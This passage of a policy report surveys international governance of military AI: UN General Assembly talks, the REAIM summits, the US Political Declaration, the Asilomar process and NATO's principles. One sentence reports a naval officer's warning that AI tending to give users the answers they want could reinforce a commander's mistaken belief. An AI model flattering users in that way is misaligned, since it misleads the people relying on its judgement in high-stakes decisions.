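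The majority can also create institutions over American objections. In February 2026 the Assembly approved a 40-member scientific panel on the impacts and risks of AI. Only the United States and Paraguay voted no, according to Broadband Breakfast's *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'* (2026). The panel deals with civilian AI and can do much of its work without American support, whereas limits on weapons depend far more on the states that own them.

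Many states do not use their right to take part. Only 96 of the UN's 193 members attended the New York consultations on autonomous weapons in 2025. The United States chose not to attend the June exchanges, but a small foreign ministry with no specialist on military AI may have little choice about attending.

### Why smaller states prefer the Assembly

More than 60 UN members have not joined the CCW and so have no say in its decisions. One of them, the Pacific island state of Kiribati, could endorse the 2025 joint statement in favour of negotiations only as an observer, but it co-sponsored Austria's resolution in the Assembly on the same terms as any other member.

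The Assembly also allows a wider discussion than the CCW, which deals mainly with the law of armed conflict. In New York, many delegations welcomed the chance to discuss human rights, the use of autonomous weapons by police and the danger that armed groups might obtain them. For a country that is more likely to face an insurgency than an invasion, these may be the more important subjects.

UNIDIR's 2025 consultations on military AI, held in five regions, also provide evidence of this preference. Afina reports in *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* that many states would rather negotiate through the UN than in initiatives outside it, and did not want REAIM to duplicate or compete with UN talks. The governments hosting the consultations were also running REAIM, so participants had no obvious reason to exaggerate their preference for the UN.

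### Too many meetings

A diplomat following the whole subject in 2026 would have had to attend the REAIM summit in Spain in February, a week of the CCW's expert group in Geneva in March, and the informal exchanges and then a two-day UNIDIR conference in June. The expert group met for another week from the end of August, the First Committee began work in New York in October, and the CCW Review Conference took place in Geneva in November. Large foreign ministries can send specialists to all of these, but a diplomat in a small mission may also have to cover trade, health and refugees.

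Just Security points out that the UN has recently had working groups on biological weapons, cybersecurity and outer space as well, and that states of all sizes struggle to keep up. It argues for a single UN process as the "center of gravity" for military AI, and warns that overlapping talks are unlikely to help anyone reach a binding agreement.

A working group would reduce this burden only if it replaced an existing process. The CCW has a mandate until 2028, and REAIM's supporters say that its summits reach companies in a way that formal UN talks do not. If both continue, the working group will add another set of meetings, and the countries it is meant to include will find it hardest to attend them all. Money for travel and training would help, as would holding related meetings in the same week, as happened in Geneva in June.

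Merging all the talks into one process also has a drawback. If that process worked by consensus, one objection could stop progress on the whole subject. With separate processes, states that cannot agree on autonomous weapons in the CCW can still discuss targeting software elsewhere.

### Offering the major powers a veto

Just Security suggests that the sponsors could make a working group more acceptable to Russia and the United States by requiring consensus for any outcome. Each could then block any outcome it found intolerable.

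The Assembly has done this before with cybersecurity, creating a working group that ran from 2021 to 2025 with instructions to adopt its final report by consensus. According to a United Nations transcript, the group's chairman told the First Committee that it held 11 sessions and adopted the report in July 2025. In *From Cyberspace to AI*, Lopez Conte (2026) looks to the UN's work on cybersecurity for lessons about military AI, including on confidence-building and accountability.

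The risk is that states would recreate the CCW with more members. But a working group would still answer to the Assembly, whose majority could create it, set its mandate and take over the text if the talks failed. Something similar happened with the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013, when Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus at the final negotiating conference. Supporters took the text to the Assembly, which adopted it by vote within a week. A state that expects to lose such a vote has more reason to compromise than Russia had in the CCW.

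The major powers know this too, and the more credible the threat of a vote is, the less a promise of consensus will reassure them. The sponsors could offer to rule out a vote in advance, but they would then give up their main advantage over the CCW.

A consensus rule might satisfy Russia, which asked for one in June, but probably not the current US administration. The United States already has a veto in the Disarmament Commission, yet it still refused to let that body discuss emerging technologies because it objects to the UN dealing with AI at all. The sponsors could therefore give Russia a veto without bringing the United States into the talks.

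A veto would do less harm in talks about hotlines or information exchanges than in talks about a ban, since states have fewer reasons to block measures that don't restrict their weapons. Several governments suggested such measures as subjects for the working group in June.

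## The REAIM summits: industry, researchers and civil society at the table

The Netherlands and South Korea started the REAIM summits before they brought military AI to the General Assembly. The summits bring together governments, companies, researchers and campaign groups. The three held so far, in The Hague (2023), Seoul (2024) and A Coruña, Spain (2026), each produced a non-binding text, and the third text received far fewer signatures than the first two.

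### Who attends, who writes and who signs

The first REAIM summit grew out of a 2021 call by the Dutch parliament for the government to work on a treaty regulating autonomous weapons, according to Dutch News' *Dutch, US sign call to action over responsible use of AI* (2023). About 2,000 people from 100 countries attended the two-day conference, which covered military AI as a whole. The Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM 2023* lists around 35 breakout sessions, 20 AI demonstrations, an academic forum and a student hub.

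All participants could join the discussions, but government representatives agreed the final text. *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024), from South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes a similar division in Seoul. Ministers and officials from more than 90 states met at a roundtable, while the wider programme consisted of three panel discussions and 47 breakout sessions.

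The rules on signing have also shifted towards governments. The 2023 text invited "all stakeholders worldwide" to join. In 2024, states could join, while companies, universities and campaign groups could "support and associate with" the text, which The Readable's *Full statement* (2024) reproduces. By 2026 governments were calling REAIM a "State-led, multistakeholder initiative", and Spain's list of endorsers contains only states.

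Anyone outside government who wants to influence a REAIM text therefore has to persuade officials before they finish it. Researchers can run a breakout session, take part in the regional consultations before a summit, or advise the hosts. Yasmin Afina of UNIDIR reported on the consultations before A Coruña and also advised on the process that led to the text.

The summits have been less open to states. The organisers did not invite Russia to The Hague or Seoul, and Fortune (2024) gives the invasion of Ukraine as the reason for its exclusion from Seoul. Vestner and Cleobury's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)* describes the General Assembly's process as more inclusive "from a State perspective". Still, the Carnegie Council (2024) called REAIM one of the few venues where Chinese and American officials met to discuss how to govern military AI.

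The first summit also took the idea of "responsible AI" beyond a group of allies. Vestner and François-Blouin, in *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit*, noted that the US and NATO already referred to it often. They doubted whether China, or countries that wanted a complete ban on autonomous weapons, would adopt it.

### Three texts

| | The Hague, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | A Coruña, 2026 |
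|---|---|---|---|
| Title | Call to Action | Blueprint for Action | Pathways to Action |
| Main content | General principles, and invitations to do research and write national strategies | Human responsibility, testing and legal reviews; human control over nuclear decisions | Practical steps on testing, buying, training and record-keeping |
| States attending | About 80 | 96 | 85 |
| States endorsing | Nearly 60 | 61 | 35 at the close, 45 by July |
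| United States | Endorsed | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| China | Endorsed | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

Press reports conflict on whether China endorsed in 2023. Reuters' *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026) said that China was not among the countries endorsing at the first two summits. This appears to be wrong for 2023. Reuters' *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence* reported at the time that China had signed. A month later, Just Security counted 57 endorsing states, including every permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia.

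The Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM Call to Action* (2023) has 25 points, and in many of them governments acknowledge that a problem exists. They admitted that they "do not and cannot fully comprehend" what AI will do to warfare. They promised to keep humans responsible for decisions, and warned against adopting AI too late or before enough testing. Academics and human rights experts objected that the text was not binding and left out problems such as AI-guided drones.

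The Seoul text was better organised and a little more demanding. It named uses that deserved particular attention, including AI-enabled weapons and software that supports combat decisions. It also described keeping humans in control of all actions critical to decisions on using nuclear weapons as "especially crucial". According to Just Security, this provision was China's main reason for rejecting the text. China had sent a delegation, but its foreign ministry spokesperson did not explain the decision when journalists asked about the summit, Fox News (2024) reported.

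By the A Coruña summit, many participants wanted to know what armed forces should do in practice. *REAIM Pathways to Action*, from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, recommends that they write testing into their procurement rules, limit each system to the uses they have tested it for, and train operators before deployment. They should also keep audit trails, report incidents and consider naming an official responsible for military AI. It suggests that countries share methods of legal review, visit each other's centres of excellence and set up ways to communicate in a crisis.

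Human control of nuclear weapons is missing from this list. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, calls the omission unsurprising because nuclear-armed states do not want conditions on their arsenals. That is only part of the explanation, since four nuclear-armed states (the US, the UK, France and Pakistan) had endorsed the Seoul text with its nuclear clause, according to *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use* (2024). Governments may have dropped the clause to regain China's support, but they did not get it.

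### Why most governments held back in A Coruña

On 5 February 2026, only 35 of the 85 states at the summit (41%) endorsed the text. In Seoul, 61 of the 96 attending states (64%) endorsed that summit's text.

The main reasons delegates gave Waldersee were that relations between the United States and its European allies had become tense, and that some governments did not want to sign joint statements while they were unsure where those relations were heading. Afina said that some were also uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, even in a non-binding document. RSIS adds that the organisers had planned the summit for the second half of 2025, and that interest faded during the delay.

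The second explanation fits the trade-off between breadth and depth, since the most detailed of the three texts drew the fewest signatures. But it probably does not explain the American decision. Two months earlier, the US had voted against a UN resolution from the same sponsors that called for little more than three days of talks, so a vaguer text in Spain might not have persuaded it either. The content may have mattered more to other governments. The UN resolution passed easily, which suggests that many states are happy to discuss military AI but wary of endorsing a list of actions.

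The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible limits but fear restricting themselves while adversaries do not. But much of the A Coruña text, such as its advice on training operators and recording failures, is worth following even if adversaries ignore it. Perhaps governments feared that critics would cite the text against them after an accident, or that voluntary steps would later become obligations.

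More states endorsed the declaration after the summit ended. RSIS counted 40 endorsements on 26 February, and Harjani (2026), in *Framing Expectations for the Fourth REAIM Summit*, counted 45 in early July. The Spanish foreign ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* also lists 45 states, of which 24 belong to NATO and 22 to the EU. Some of the states that endorsed later may only have needed approval from their capitals. The first day's count therefore exaggerated the fall in support, but the total is still well below Seoul's.

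The list contains four African and three Latin American states, but not Brazil, Mexico, South Africa or India. It also contains Austria, one of the treaty supporters whose interest Vestner and François-Blouin had doubted.

### What outside participants add

Engineers and researchers often understand failures that diplomats have never had to consider. In Seoul, a panel of defence scientists and academics discussed how to test "human-machine teams", meaning people and software working together. Helmer, Boardman and colleagues (2024), in *Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI*, observe that most discussion had been about testing algorithms. Testing a program alone might show that it identifies vehicles accurately in a laboratory, but would miss the bad decisions it could lead to in a command post, for example because a tired officer misreads the display.

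Two of the five organisers of that session worked for the British defence laboratory and the Australian Army, so the line between officials and outsiders is not always clear. The summits can also bring together technical staff from different governments who would not normally attend arms control talks.

At a hybrid discussion that UNIDIR organised in June 2025, Alexi Drew of the International Committee of the Red Cross warned that an AI system may not work as intended when an army moves it to a new setting. Commander Bagus Jatmiko of the Indonesian Navy warned that AI that tends to give users the answer they want could reinforce a mistaken belief when a commander is under pressure. Digital Watch's *WS #123 Responsible AI in Security Governance Risks and Innovation* (2025) records the discussion.

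Companies can spot some of these problems before their customers do, and fixing a basic design flaw may be expensive by the time an army tests the finished product. Michael Karimian of Microsoft argued at the same event that companies are well placed to identify risks during development and should document what their systems can and cannot do.

Outsiders can collect evidence of harm, which armed forces have reason not to publicise. Jingjie He of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences described a project in which Amnesty International used AI and 29,000 volunteers to examine satellite images of Darfur, Sudan. Such images can show a destroyed village even if governments keep investigators out, but they are much less useful for determining whether software chose the target.

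Finally, public pressure can get a subject onto the agenda. The Dutch parliament's motion helped bring about the first summit, and campaigners had already been asking for a treaty on autonomous weapons for years. REAIM did not produce one. Its texts cover much more than autonomous weapons but commit governments to less than a treaty would.

### Have they changed a text?

The clearest case involves the Global Commission on REAIM, an expert panel the Dutch government set up at the first summit. Its report, *Responsible by Design* (2025), came out five months before the A Coruña summit. Governments there noted the report and urged armed forces to take a "responsible by design" approach, which means considering law, safety and accountability from the earliest planning stages. The phrase does not appear in the two earlier summit texts.

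RSIS compared the report with the A Coruña text in detail and found that the text generally reflects the commission's three guiding principles but includes only two of its five core recommendations. These were to base military AI on ethics and international law, and to adopt national policies that keep humans responsible. Governments had already accepted both ideas in broad terms in The Hague and Seoul.

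The commission's other three proposals called for a new legally binding agreement on human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, a new permanent forum for dialogue, and a new central network of experts to spread knowledge. RSIS thinks governments were wary of the cost of new institutions. The commission seems to have helped governments develop ideas they already liked, but it could not get them to accept a new obligation.

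The sessions on testing may also have influenced the A Coruña text, which calls for operators to help develop and test systems and mentions training, fatigue and user interface design. These points all fit the concerns of Helmer and colleagues. Afina reports that UNIDIR's consultations before the summit included a tabletop exercise on buying military AI and checking its reliability, and the text covers both. But the same ideas were circulating inside defence ministries, so the similarity does not prove that the sessions or the exercise influenced the text.

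Other sessions had no visible effect on the A Coruña text. In Seoul, the Geneva Centre for Security Policy organised a panel on what might happen as AI combines with synthetic biology and neurotechnology. *REAIM2024_Full Summary Report* records several recommendations, including scientific review bodies within existing treaties and an international research centre. The A Coruña text mentions neither technology.

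Outsiders have sometimes had more influence in other forums. Campaigners helped put assistance for victims into the Mine Ban Treaty, and in the CCW the Red Cross suggested a clarification of "lethal" that most states liked. In both cases they were present while governments argued over wording and could offer a solution to a particular problem. Thousands of people attend REAIM, but most of them are not involved in the drafting. Outsiders' influence may depend more on their access to the drafting than on how many of them the hosts invite.

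### What their participation costs

Some participants have products to sell. A firm that sells targeting software may give excellent advice on testing it but is unlikely to recommend that armies buy less of it. South Korean companies exhibited military AI in the lobby of the Lotte Hotel throughout the Seoul summit and, according to the foreign ministry, promoted it to visitors from around the world. The Government of the Netherlands (2023) reported that companies could also showcase their products in The Hague, at a "Responsible Innovation Hub".

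Commercial secrecy also limits what companies will share. The 2023 text encouraged them to exchange good practices while "bearing in mind" national security and proprietary information. Jingjie He doubted that companies would open their algorithms to scrutiny, because they protect their core technology. Investigators may need access to those algorithms to learn why a system failed.

Companies may exaggerate what AI can do, and officials who believe them could rush to buy it. Independent researchers can help correct such claims. Just Security's *Artificial Urgency* (2026), a reflection on hype at the third summit, notes that the organisers opened with a panel on the technology itself.

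Governments are unlikely to discuss their secrets in front of campaigners who may publish them or companies competing for contracts. The A Coruña text's request that states share information applies only "where consistent with national security", and each state can decide what that means. Mixed meetings are therefore better suited to discussing how to test a system than to discussing the results.

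Consultation also takes time. The Global Commission met on several continents, and HCSS, the Hague research centre that serves as its secretariat, describes one meeting in Stellenbosch, South Africa. The Commission published its report two and a half years after its creation, when the second summit had already ended. Participants also cannot follow all 47 breakout sessions held over two days.

Opening the talks to everyone may also unfairly give more influence to those who already have it, because large technology companies can afford to attend every meeting, while the people living where armies use the weapons usually cannot. During the UNIDIR discussion, George Aden Maggett, a judge on Egypt's Supreme Court, asked who is responsible when companies in rich countries build systems that affect people in poorer ones.

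However, these drawbacks are unlike those of adding another state with a veto. Companies and campaigners cannot block a REAIM text, and governments can ignore their advice, as they ignored most of the commission's more ambitious recommendations. Delegates attributed the low number of endorsements in A Coruña to relations between governments and the content of the commitments, so excluding outsiders would probably not have brought back the US or China.

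### UNIDIR, the Global Commission and Asilomar

Three other initiatives bring outsiders into the discussion in different ways.

| | UNIDIR roundtable and conference | Global Commission on REAIM | Asilomar process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Began | 2024; first conference in 2025 | 2023 | 2026 |
| Organiser | A UN research institute, with Microsoft | A commission that the Dutch foreign ministry launched | A US research centre on weapons proliferation |
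| Subject | AI in security and defence | Military AI | AI and nuclear and biological weapons |
| Main product | Research, and advice to UN talks | A report with five core recommendations | Seven principles |
| Link with governments | Contributes to UN processes | Governments noted its report in A Coruña | Officials attend, but governments do not negotiate |

UNIDIR's Roundtable for AI, Security and Ethics includes experts from Russia as well as China and the United States. They attend as individuals and can discuss problems without committing their governments, which may make it easier to bring them together. Nearly 500 people took part in the first conference, in March 2025, according to UNIDIR. The institute held it shortly before the deadline for submitting views on military AI to the UN secretary-general, so that the submissions could draw on participants' ideas. It held a second in Geneva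 in June 2026, the day after the General Assembly's informal exchanges ended.

UNIDIR (2026) explains that the UN human rights office is helping to develop the institute's voluntary guidelines for companies. The institute is a useful neutral host, but Jingjie He mentioned the roundtable's funding difficulties in 2025. The partnership with Microsoft also gives a major technology company a prominent place in the roundtable.

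The Asilomar process has a narrower subject than REAIM. In April 2026 the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies invited more than 100 people from AI companies, universities, think tanks, governments and US national laboratories to Pacific Grove, California. The name recalls a 1975 conference at the same site, where biologists discussed the risks of recombinant DNA. Shaw, Herzog and Potter, who helped organise the new meeting, argue in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (2026) that REAIM has done important work but is so broad that nuclear and biological weapons can be overlooked.

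After the meeting, the organisers published seven principles, which include protecting human survival and requiring AI developers to help anticipate risks. Another is that decisions to use nuclear weapons must remain under meaningful human control, a subject that governments had left out in A Coruña two months earlier. Experts can agree on such a statement more easily because it does not bind any nuclear-armed state.

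For some dangers, the consent of companies may matter most. If a laboratory decides not to release a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, that decision has an effect even if no government signs anything. In Falkner's terms, Asilomar could become a club of the relevant with companies as members. Such a club would work less well for military uses, since an army can build its own system or hire a less cautious supplier.

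Shaw and colleagues report that several leading AI companies and multiple states support continuing the process, but that many firms and investors do not yet see restraint on nuclear and biological weapons as their responsibility. They warn that a process run mainly by Western powers and rich companies would lack legitimacy. A second conference is due in April 2027, with UNIDIR as a partner.

### The Nairobi summit

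Kenya will host the next REAIM summit the same month. Its technology envoy, Philip Thigo, made the announcement in Geneva in June 2026, and the summit will be the first in Africa (Etyang, 2026, *Kenya to host global military AI summit in 2027*). Kenya originally gave the dates as 7 to 8 April. By October it had moved them to 14 to 15 April (Kenya's Ministry of Defence, *Kenya Champions Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) to Shape Global Security*).

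Harjani argues that Kenya should stop treating another declaration as the main goal. It could instead set up working groups to write guidelines on particular problems, expand regional training, and create a permanent forum for talking to companies. In Harjani's view, REAIM is better suited than the General Assembly to technical subjects such as testing and AI's effect on military decisions.

Working groups would bring outside experts closer to the drafting, where they seem to have the most influence. A permanent forum for companies would be more useful if it also included the researchers and humanitarian groups who study what happens after a sale, because officials might otherwise hear mainly from suppliers.

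Dropping the declaration might also make it easier for the US and China to attend, since they would not have to refuse to sign it. But campaigners would then have no new promises to hold governments to, and armed forces have yet to show how many of the steps in the A Coruña text they will take.

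## The US Political Declaration: a coalition led by one power

At the first REAIM summit, in February 2023, US Under Secretary of State Bonnie Jenkins announced a separate text, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. The United States had drafted it and invited other governments to endorse it. Nearly 60 did so by October 2024, but work on it stopped after a new US administration took office in January 2025.

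### From Pentagon policy to an international text

Much of the declaration came from rules the US Department of Defense had already written for itself. The department adopted five ethical principles for AI in 2020 and updated Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, in January 2023. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a note published by the American Society of International Law, describes the declaration as an international version of these rules and of NATO's similar principles. All were meant to make military AI safer without prohibiting it.

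The first version listed twelve practices, and by late October 2023 no government had publicly endorsed it. The United States then issued a revised text with ten measures, and on 1 November Vice President Kamala Harris announced that 32 states had signed up, according to *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Steene and Jenks, 2023). Steene, a Pentagon official who helped develop the declaration, and Jenks, an army lawyer, give allies and partners some of the credit for the revised text. They do not say who asked for which changes, but other governments seem to have had at least some influence before they signed.

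### What a defence ministry should do

The final text, as reproduced in Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, contains ten measures. Two are more general than the other eight: armed forces should adopt the principles, and their staff should take appropriate care.

| Subject | What the ministry should do |
|---|---|
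| Law | Take steps such as legal reviews to ensure that its forces use AI lawfully |
| Senior oversight | Have senior officials oversee the development and deployment of high-consequence systems |
| Purpose | Give each system explicit, well-defined uses |
| Testing | Test systems throughout their lives, and monitor those that keep learning |
| Training | Teach users and the officers who approve use what a system can and cannot do, and how to avoid automation bias |
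| Records | Make methods, data sources and documentation auditable by its own staff |
| Bias | Take active steps to minimise unintended bias |
| Failures | Be able to detect unintended behaviour and to disengage or deactivate a system |

Steene and Jenks cite Directive 3000.09 as an example of senior oversight. It requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before fielding. They also explain that the Declaration refers to "unintended" bias because some bias may be deliberate. For instance, an army short of air defence officers might want its promotion software to favour them.

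The declaration covers everything from weapons to payroll software. It therefore applies to targeting systems such as Maven, which a treaty on autonomous weapons would probably leave out. But it bans nothing, creates no legal duties and does not mention nuclear weapons. *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (Depp, 2024) urged Washington to do more to secure human control over nuclear weapons.

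### Mostly allies

As of 13 November 2023, 45 states besides the United States had endorsed the U.S. State Department's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023). About two-thirds were US treaty allies: 28 NATO members, plus Australia, Japan and South Korea. Norway and Poland were the only NATO members that had not endorsed it, and Poland was the only EU member that had not.

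By January 2024, 51 states had endorsed the declaration, including the United States. DefenseScoop's *US eyes first multinational meeting to implement new responsible AI declaration* (2024) reported that Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon official, was proud that the group was "not just the usual suspects". His description was fair, since the list included Austria, Ireland, Singapore, Liberia, Libya, Malawi and Morocco. However, few of the countries outside the American alliances were important military powers.

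China, Russia, India and Israel were not on the November list. *US-led AI declaration on responsible military use sees 45 countries join* (Wang) cites analysts who thought China was more interested in multilateral discussions than in limiting its military options. China had endorsed the Dutch-led Call to Action at the summit where Jenkins announced the American text, but according to the Carnegie Council it had still not joined the American declaration in September 2024. This suggests China may have objected partly to Washington's leadership. The American text was also more specific than the Call to Action, so its content may have mattered too.

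### One plenary and three working groups

Endorsers first met on 19 and 20 March 2024 at the University of Maryland. The university's *Global Leaders Convene at UMD to Advance Responsible AI* reports 161 representatives from 60 countries, some of them online. Fourteen of these countries had not endorsed the declaration and took part as observers, which made the meeting somewhat more open than one limited to endorsers.

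The governments set up three working groups, which Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push* (2024) describes:

- The United States and Bahrain led work on "assurance", which covered well-defined uses, testing and safeguards against failure.
- Canada and Portugal led the group on "accountability", which dealt with training, documentation and the care that staff should take.
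- Austria led the group on "oversight", covering legal reviews, supervision by senior officials and unintended bias.

The groups were to work for a year and report to a second plenary in 2025. Much of the Maryland agenda came from the Pentagon, including a presentation of its Responsible AI Toolkit, an online guide for people who build or buy military AI. Madeline Mortelmans, a senior Pentagon official, said the US did not want to impose its standards on countries with different institutions and levels of technology. She mentioned Ukraine as a partner whose experience others could learn from.

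Mallory Stewart, an assistant secretary of state, argued that governments needed somewhere to discuss practical difficulties in private. The UN brought all countries together and REAIM included activists, but neither was quite that kind of forum. Her argument is reasonable, but governments are unlikely to share military secrets in a meeting of 60 countries.

### Did endorsers change their policies?

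There is little public evidence on whether the Declaration has changed states' policies. South Korea, Ukraine and the Netherlands said in Maryland that they were developing policies to put the principles into practice. All three had other reasons to do this: South Korea and the Netherlands were running the REAIM summits, and Ukraine was already using AI in a war. The United States probably had to change least, because the Declaration largely followed existing US rules.

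Endorsers promised to "release appropriate information" about what they had done. The declaration sets no deadline or common format for this, and each government decides what is appropriate. A ministry that already tested its systems could endorse the text without changing anything, and outsiders would struggle to tell that ministry from one that had started testing because of the declaration.

The working groups might have made comparison easier. Governments that agree on "rigorous" testing may still disagree about how many tests a drone needs, or how often it can fail. The assurance group could have examined such questions, but it had less than a year before the US administration changed.

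### What happened after January 2025

Vestner and Cleobury wrote in February 2026 that the process had stopped with the change of administration. They mention only one plenary, so the second presumably never took place. In July, Just Security also reported that Washington had suspended its efforts, despite considerable support among like-minded states. The US government appears not to have announced a suspension, and it could stop the meetings without withdrawing from the declaration.

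American policy had moved away from the declaration's approach. In September 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, promised "maximum lethality, not tepid legality", as Hiebert recalls in *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 mentioned responsible AI only in a subtitle and called for "hard-nosed realism", according to Vestner and Cleobury. A year after its planned date, the second plenary had still not taken place, and the Pentagon, which had supplied most of the first plenary's agenda, had lost interest in responsible AI.

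The Pentagon is also rewriting the directive that inspired parts of the declaration. In June 2026 President Donald Trump ordered an update within 90 days, but the government had not published one by late September, according to 凤凰网's *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Washington Post. If the new version drops senior reviews, the United States may no longer follow a practice it asked dozens of other countries to adopt.

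Other endorsers continued to work on military AI, but mostly outside the declaration. Capacity's *US and China snub military AI agreement at global summit* reported that Canada, France, Germany, Britain, the Netherlands and South Korea signed the REAIM text in A Coruña. None of them seems to have taken over the American-led process. Horowitz, who had promoted the declaration from inside the Pentagon, was by then at the Council on Foreign Relations. He and Lauren Kahn suggested that REAIM absorb some of the declaration's work on helping countries develop expertise, and that middle powers go ahead without worrying too much about whether Washington and Beijing took part.

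Some allies now cooperate with Washington separately. In September 2026, Britain announced a partnership with the US on AI and autonomy, intended partly to help their forces operate together. Cole and Wilkinson report in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026) that some British policymakers fear becoming more dependent on an ally they cannot trust. Such partnerships may include useful safeguards, but they don't give the other endorsers a common standard.

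### The case for a text written by one government

Washington gathered support for the declaration quickly, with 45 endorsements within nine months of announcing the first version and within two weeks of announcing the first endorsers. By contrast, the CCW's expert group took about three years to produce its 11 guiding principles.

The procedure probably explains more of this difference than the small number of participants does. No government could block the text, so a state that disliked it could only ask Washington for changes or stay out. Most of the measures were also worth following regardless of what other countries did, so endorsers did not have to give up an advantage over their rivals. The small number of participants does not explain much, because nearly 60 countries eventually joined, almost half as many as belong to the CCW.

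The declaration was more practical than many diplomatic texts because an official could assign its measures to the lawyers, engineers and training staff responsible for them. It covered development as well as use, whereas the CCW report of September 2026 left out references to design and development. According to a SIPRI essay, inclusive talks can become slow or superficial when participants have very different levels of knowledge. By drafting first, the US avoided settling every technical point in a large meeting, but it still needed the working groups to explain how countries should apply the measures.

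Supporters also hoped more countries would join over time, and Depp called the declaration a blueprint for a growing consensus. Membership grew from 46 countries, including the US, in November 2023 to nearly 60 by October 2024, but China did not join. Leaving a declaration open to new members is useful only if they have a reason to join, and this one offered rivals little beyond advice from a government they distrusted.

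### The criticisms

The Declaration's most serious weakness is that it has no verification. Steene and Jenks confirm that the measure on audits gives no one outside a country's own defence establishment the right to see its data or documents. The word "appropriate" or "appropriately" appears in six of the ten measures. Some flexibility makes sense, because payroll software does not need the same tests as a missile, but this wording also makes a broken promise hard to identify.

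Press reports blamed the American strike on the school in Minab in February 2026 partly on overreliance on AI. The declaration's measure on training should help prevent such overreliance, but it contains no procedure for other endorsers to ask how the US had trained the officers involved or whether the system had worked as intended.

Russia and China also did not endorse the declaration. Their absence matters less for commitments on testing and training, which make endorsers' own forces safer, than it would for a ban. But it means the declaration could do little about how either country used AI.

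An official at the campaign group Stop Killer Robots had a different objection and saw the declaration as an attempt to undermine a treaty on autonomous weapons, calling it "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years". The US did prefer voluntary measures to a treaty. In May 2023, it and six other governments submitted draft articles to the CCW that mostly restated existing law, and five of those six later endorsed the declaration.

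However, endorsing the declaration did not prevent governments from supporting a treaty. Of the 45 endorsers on the November 2023 list, 18 joined the September 2025 statement calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons, according to the names listed by Bruun and colleagues. Austria led both the declaration's oversight group and the UN resolutions on autonomous weapons. The declaration says that it does not prejudge talks elsewhere. It may have given reluctant governments a convenient alternative to a treaty, but there is little sign that it changed the minds of those that already wanted one.

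Washington has since weakened its own case for voluntary rules by not sustaining its effort to put the earlier guidelines into practice. IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* (2026) reported that in November 2026 it still favoured guidelines over binding limits. Other governments could reasonably ask why new guidelines would last any longer than that effort did.

### The AI Partnership for Defense

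The Pentagon also runs a smaller group, the AI Partnership for Defense, which began in September 2020 with 13 countries and now has 16. Its members are defence institutions that exchange advice on using AI but do not write rules for other countries to endorse.

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) organises the partnership, whose officials have discussed how to work with technology companies, protect AI systems and improve data. Norway co-hosted the seventh meeting, on high-quality data, although it was not on the declaration's first list of endorsers. The tenth meeting, in October 2024, was the first in person and dealt with putting responsible AI into practice, according to CDAO's *In-Person PfD on RAI Ignites Engagement* (2024).

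The partnership was still meeting after the change of administration. CDAO (2025) reports an eleventh meeting on 25 June 2025, on how to choose uses for AI and make them effective. A group that helps the US and its allies use AI together is easier to justify to an administration that wants faster adoption and dislikes international rules. But the topic had moved from responsible use to effectiveness, and one meeting is not enough to show whether safety will remain part of the group's work.

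### Depending on one leader

American leadership gave the declaration much of its early strength. The United States had a draft ready, more than a decade of experience with rules on autonomous weapons, and close relations with most of the governments it wanted to recruit. It could also bring senior officials to a meeting. Few other endorsers could have acted as quickly.

The same arrangement left the process exposed to an American election. Canada, Portugal, Bahrain and Austria already had roles in the working groups and could have tried to continue without the US. They may have lacked the staff or money to do so, or not wanted to run an American initiative against Washington's wishes. REAIM also lost American support, but a different country has hosted each summit, and Kenya is preparing the next one.

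Endorsing states can still follow the ten measures, since nothing in the text depends on further meetings. A ministry that has written testing and training requirements into its own rules can keep them even though Washington has lost interest. Ministries that were waiting for the working groups to explain how to implement the measures have less guidance to work from.

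## NATO: common rules among military allies

NATO adopted its own principles for military AI in October 2021, sixteen months before the United States announced its declaration. The principles have outlasted the change of administration in Washington because every member would have to agree to drop them. But the United States can also veto anything stronger, and the principles create no legal duty for any country's forces.

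### What NATO can decide

NATO's 32 members decide by consensus, so Iceland, which has no army, has the same formal veto as the United States.

The alliance can set policy for its own headquarters and commands, and it buys some equipment with common funds. It can also agree technical standards, so that one ally's aircraft can refuel from another's tanker or two armies can fire the same ammunition. But national governments own almost all the forces and weapons, and each decides whether to apply a standard at home. A NATO policy on AI is therefore, for most purposes, a political commitment. NATO does have a permanent staff and regular meetings, which the American declaration lacked once Washington stopped organising it.

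### Six principles and a review board

The 2021 strategy was meant to speed up the use of AI across the alliance and make that use secure and trustworthy, according to NATO's *Innovation and technology adoption* (2026). It contains six "principles of responsible use".

| Principle | What allies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| Lawfulness | Develop and use AI in line with national and international law |
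| Responsibility and accountability | Use appropriate judgment and care, and keep humans clearly responsible |
| Explainability and traceability | Make systems understandable enough for people to review them |
| Reliability | Give each system a well-defined use, and test it for that use throughout its life |
| Governability | Be able to detect unintended behaviour and switch a system off |
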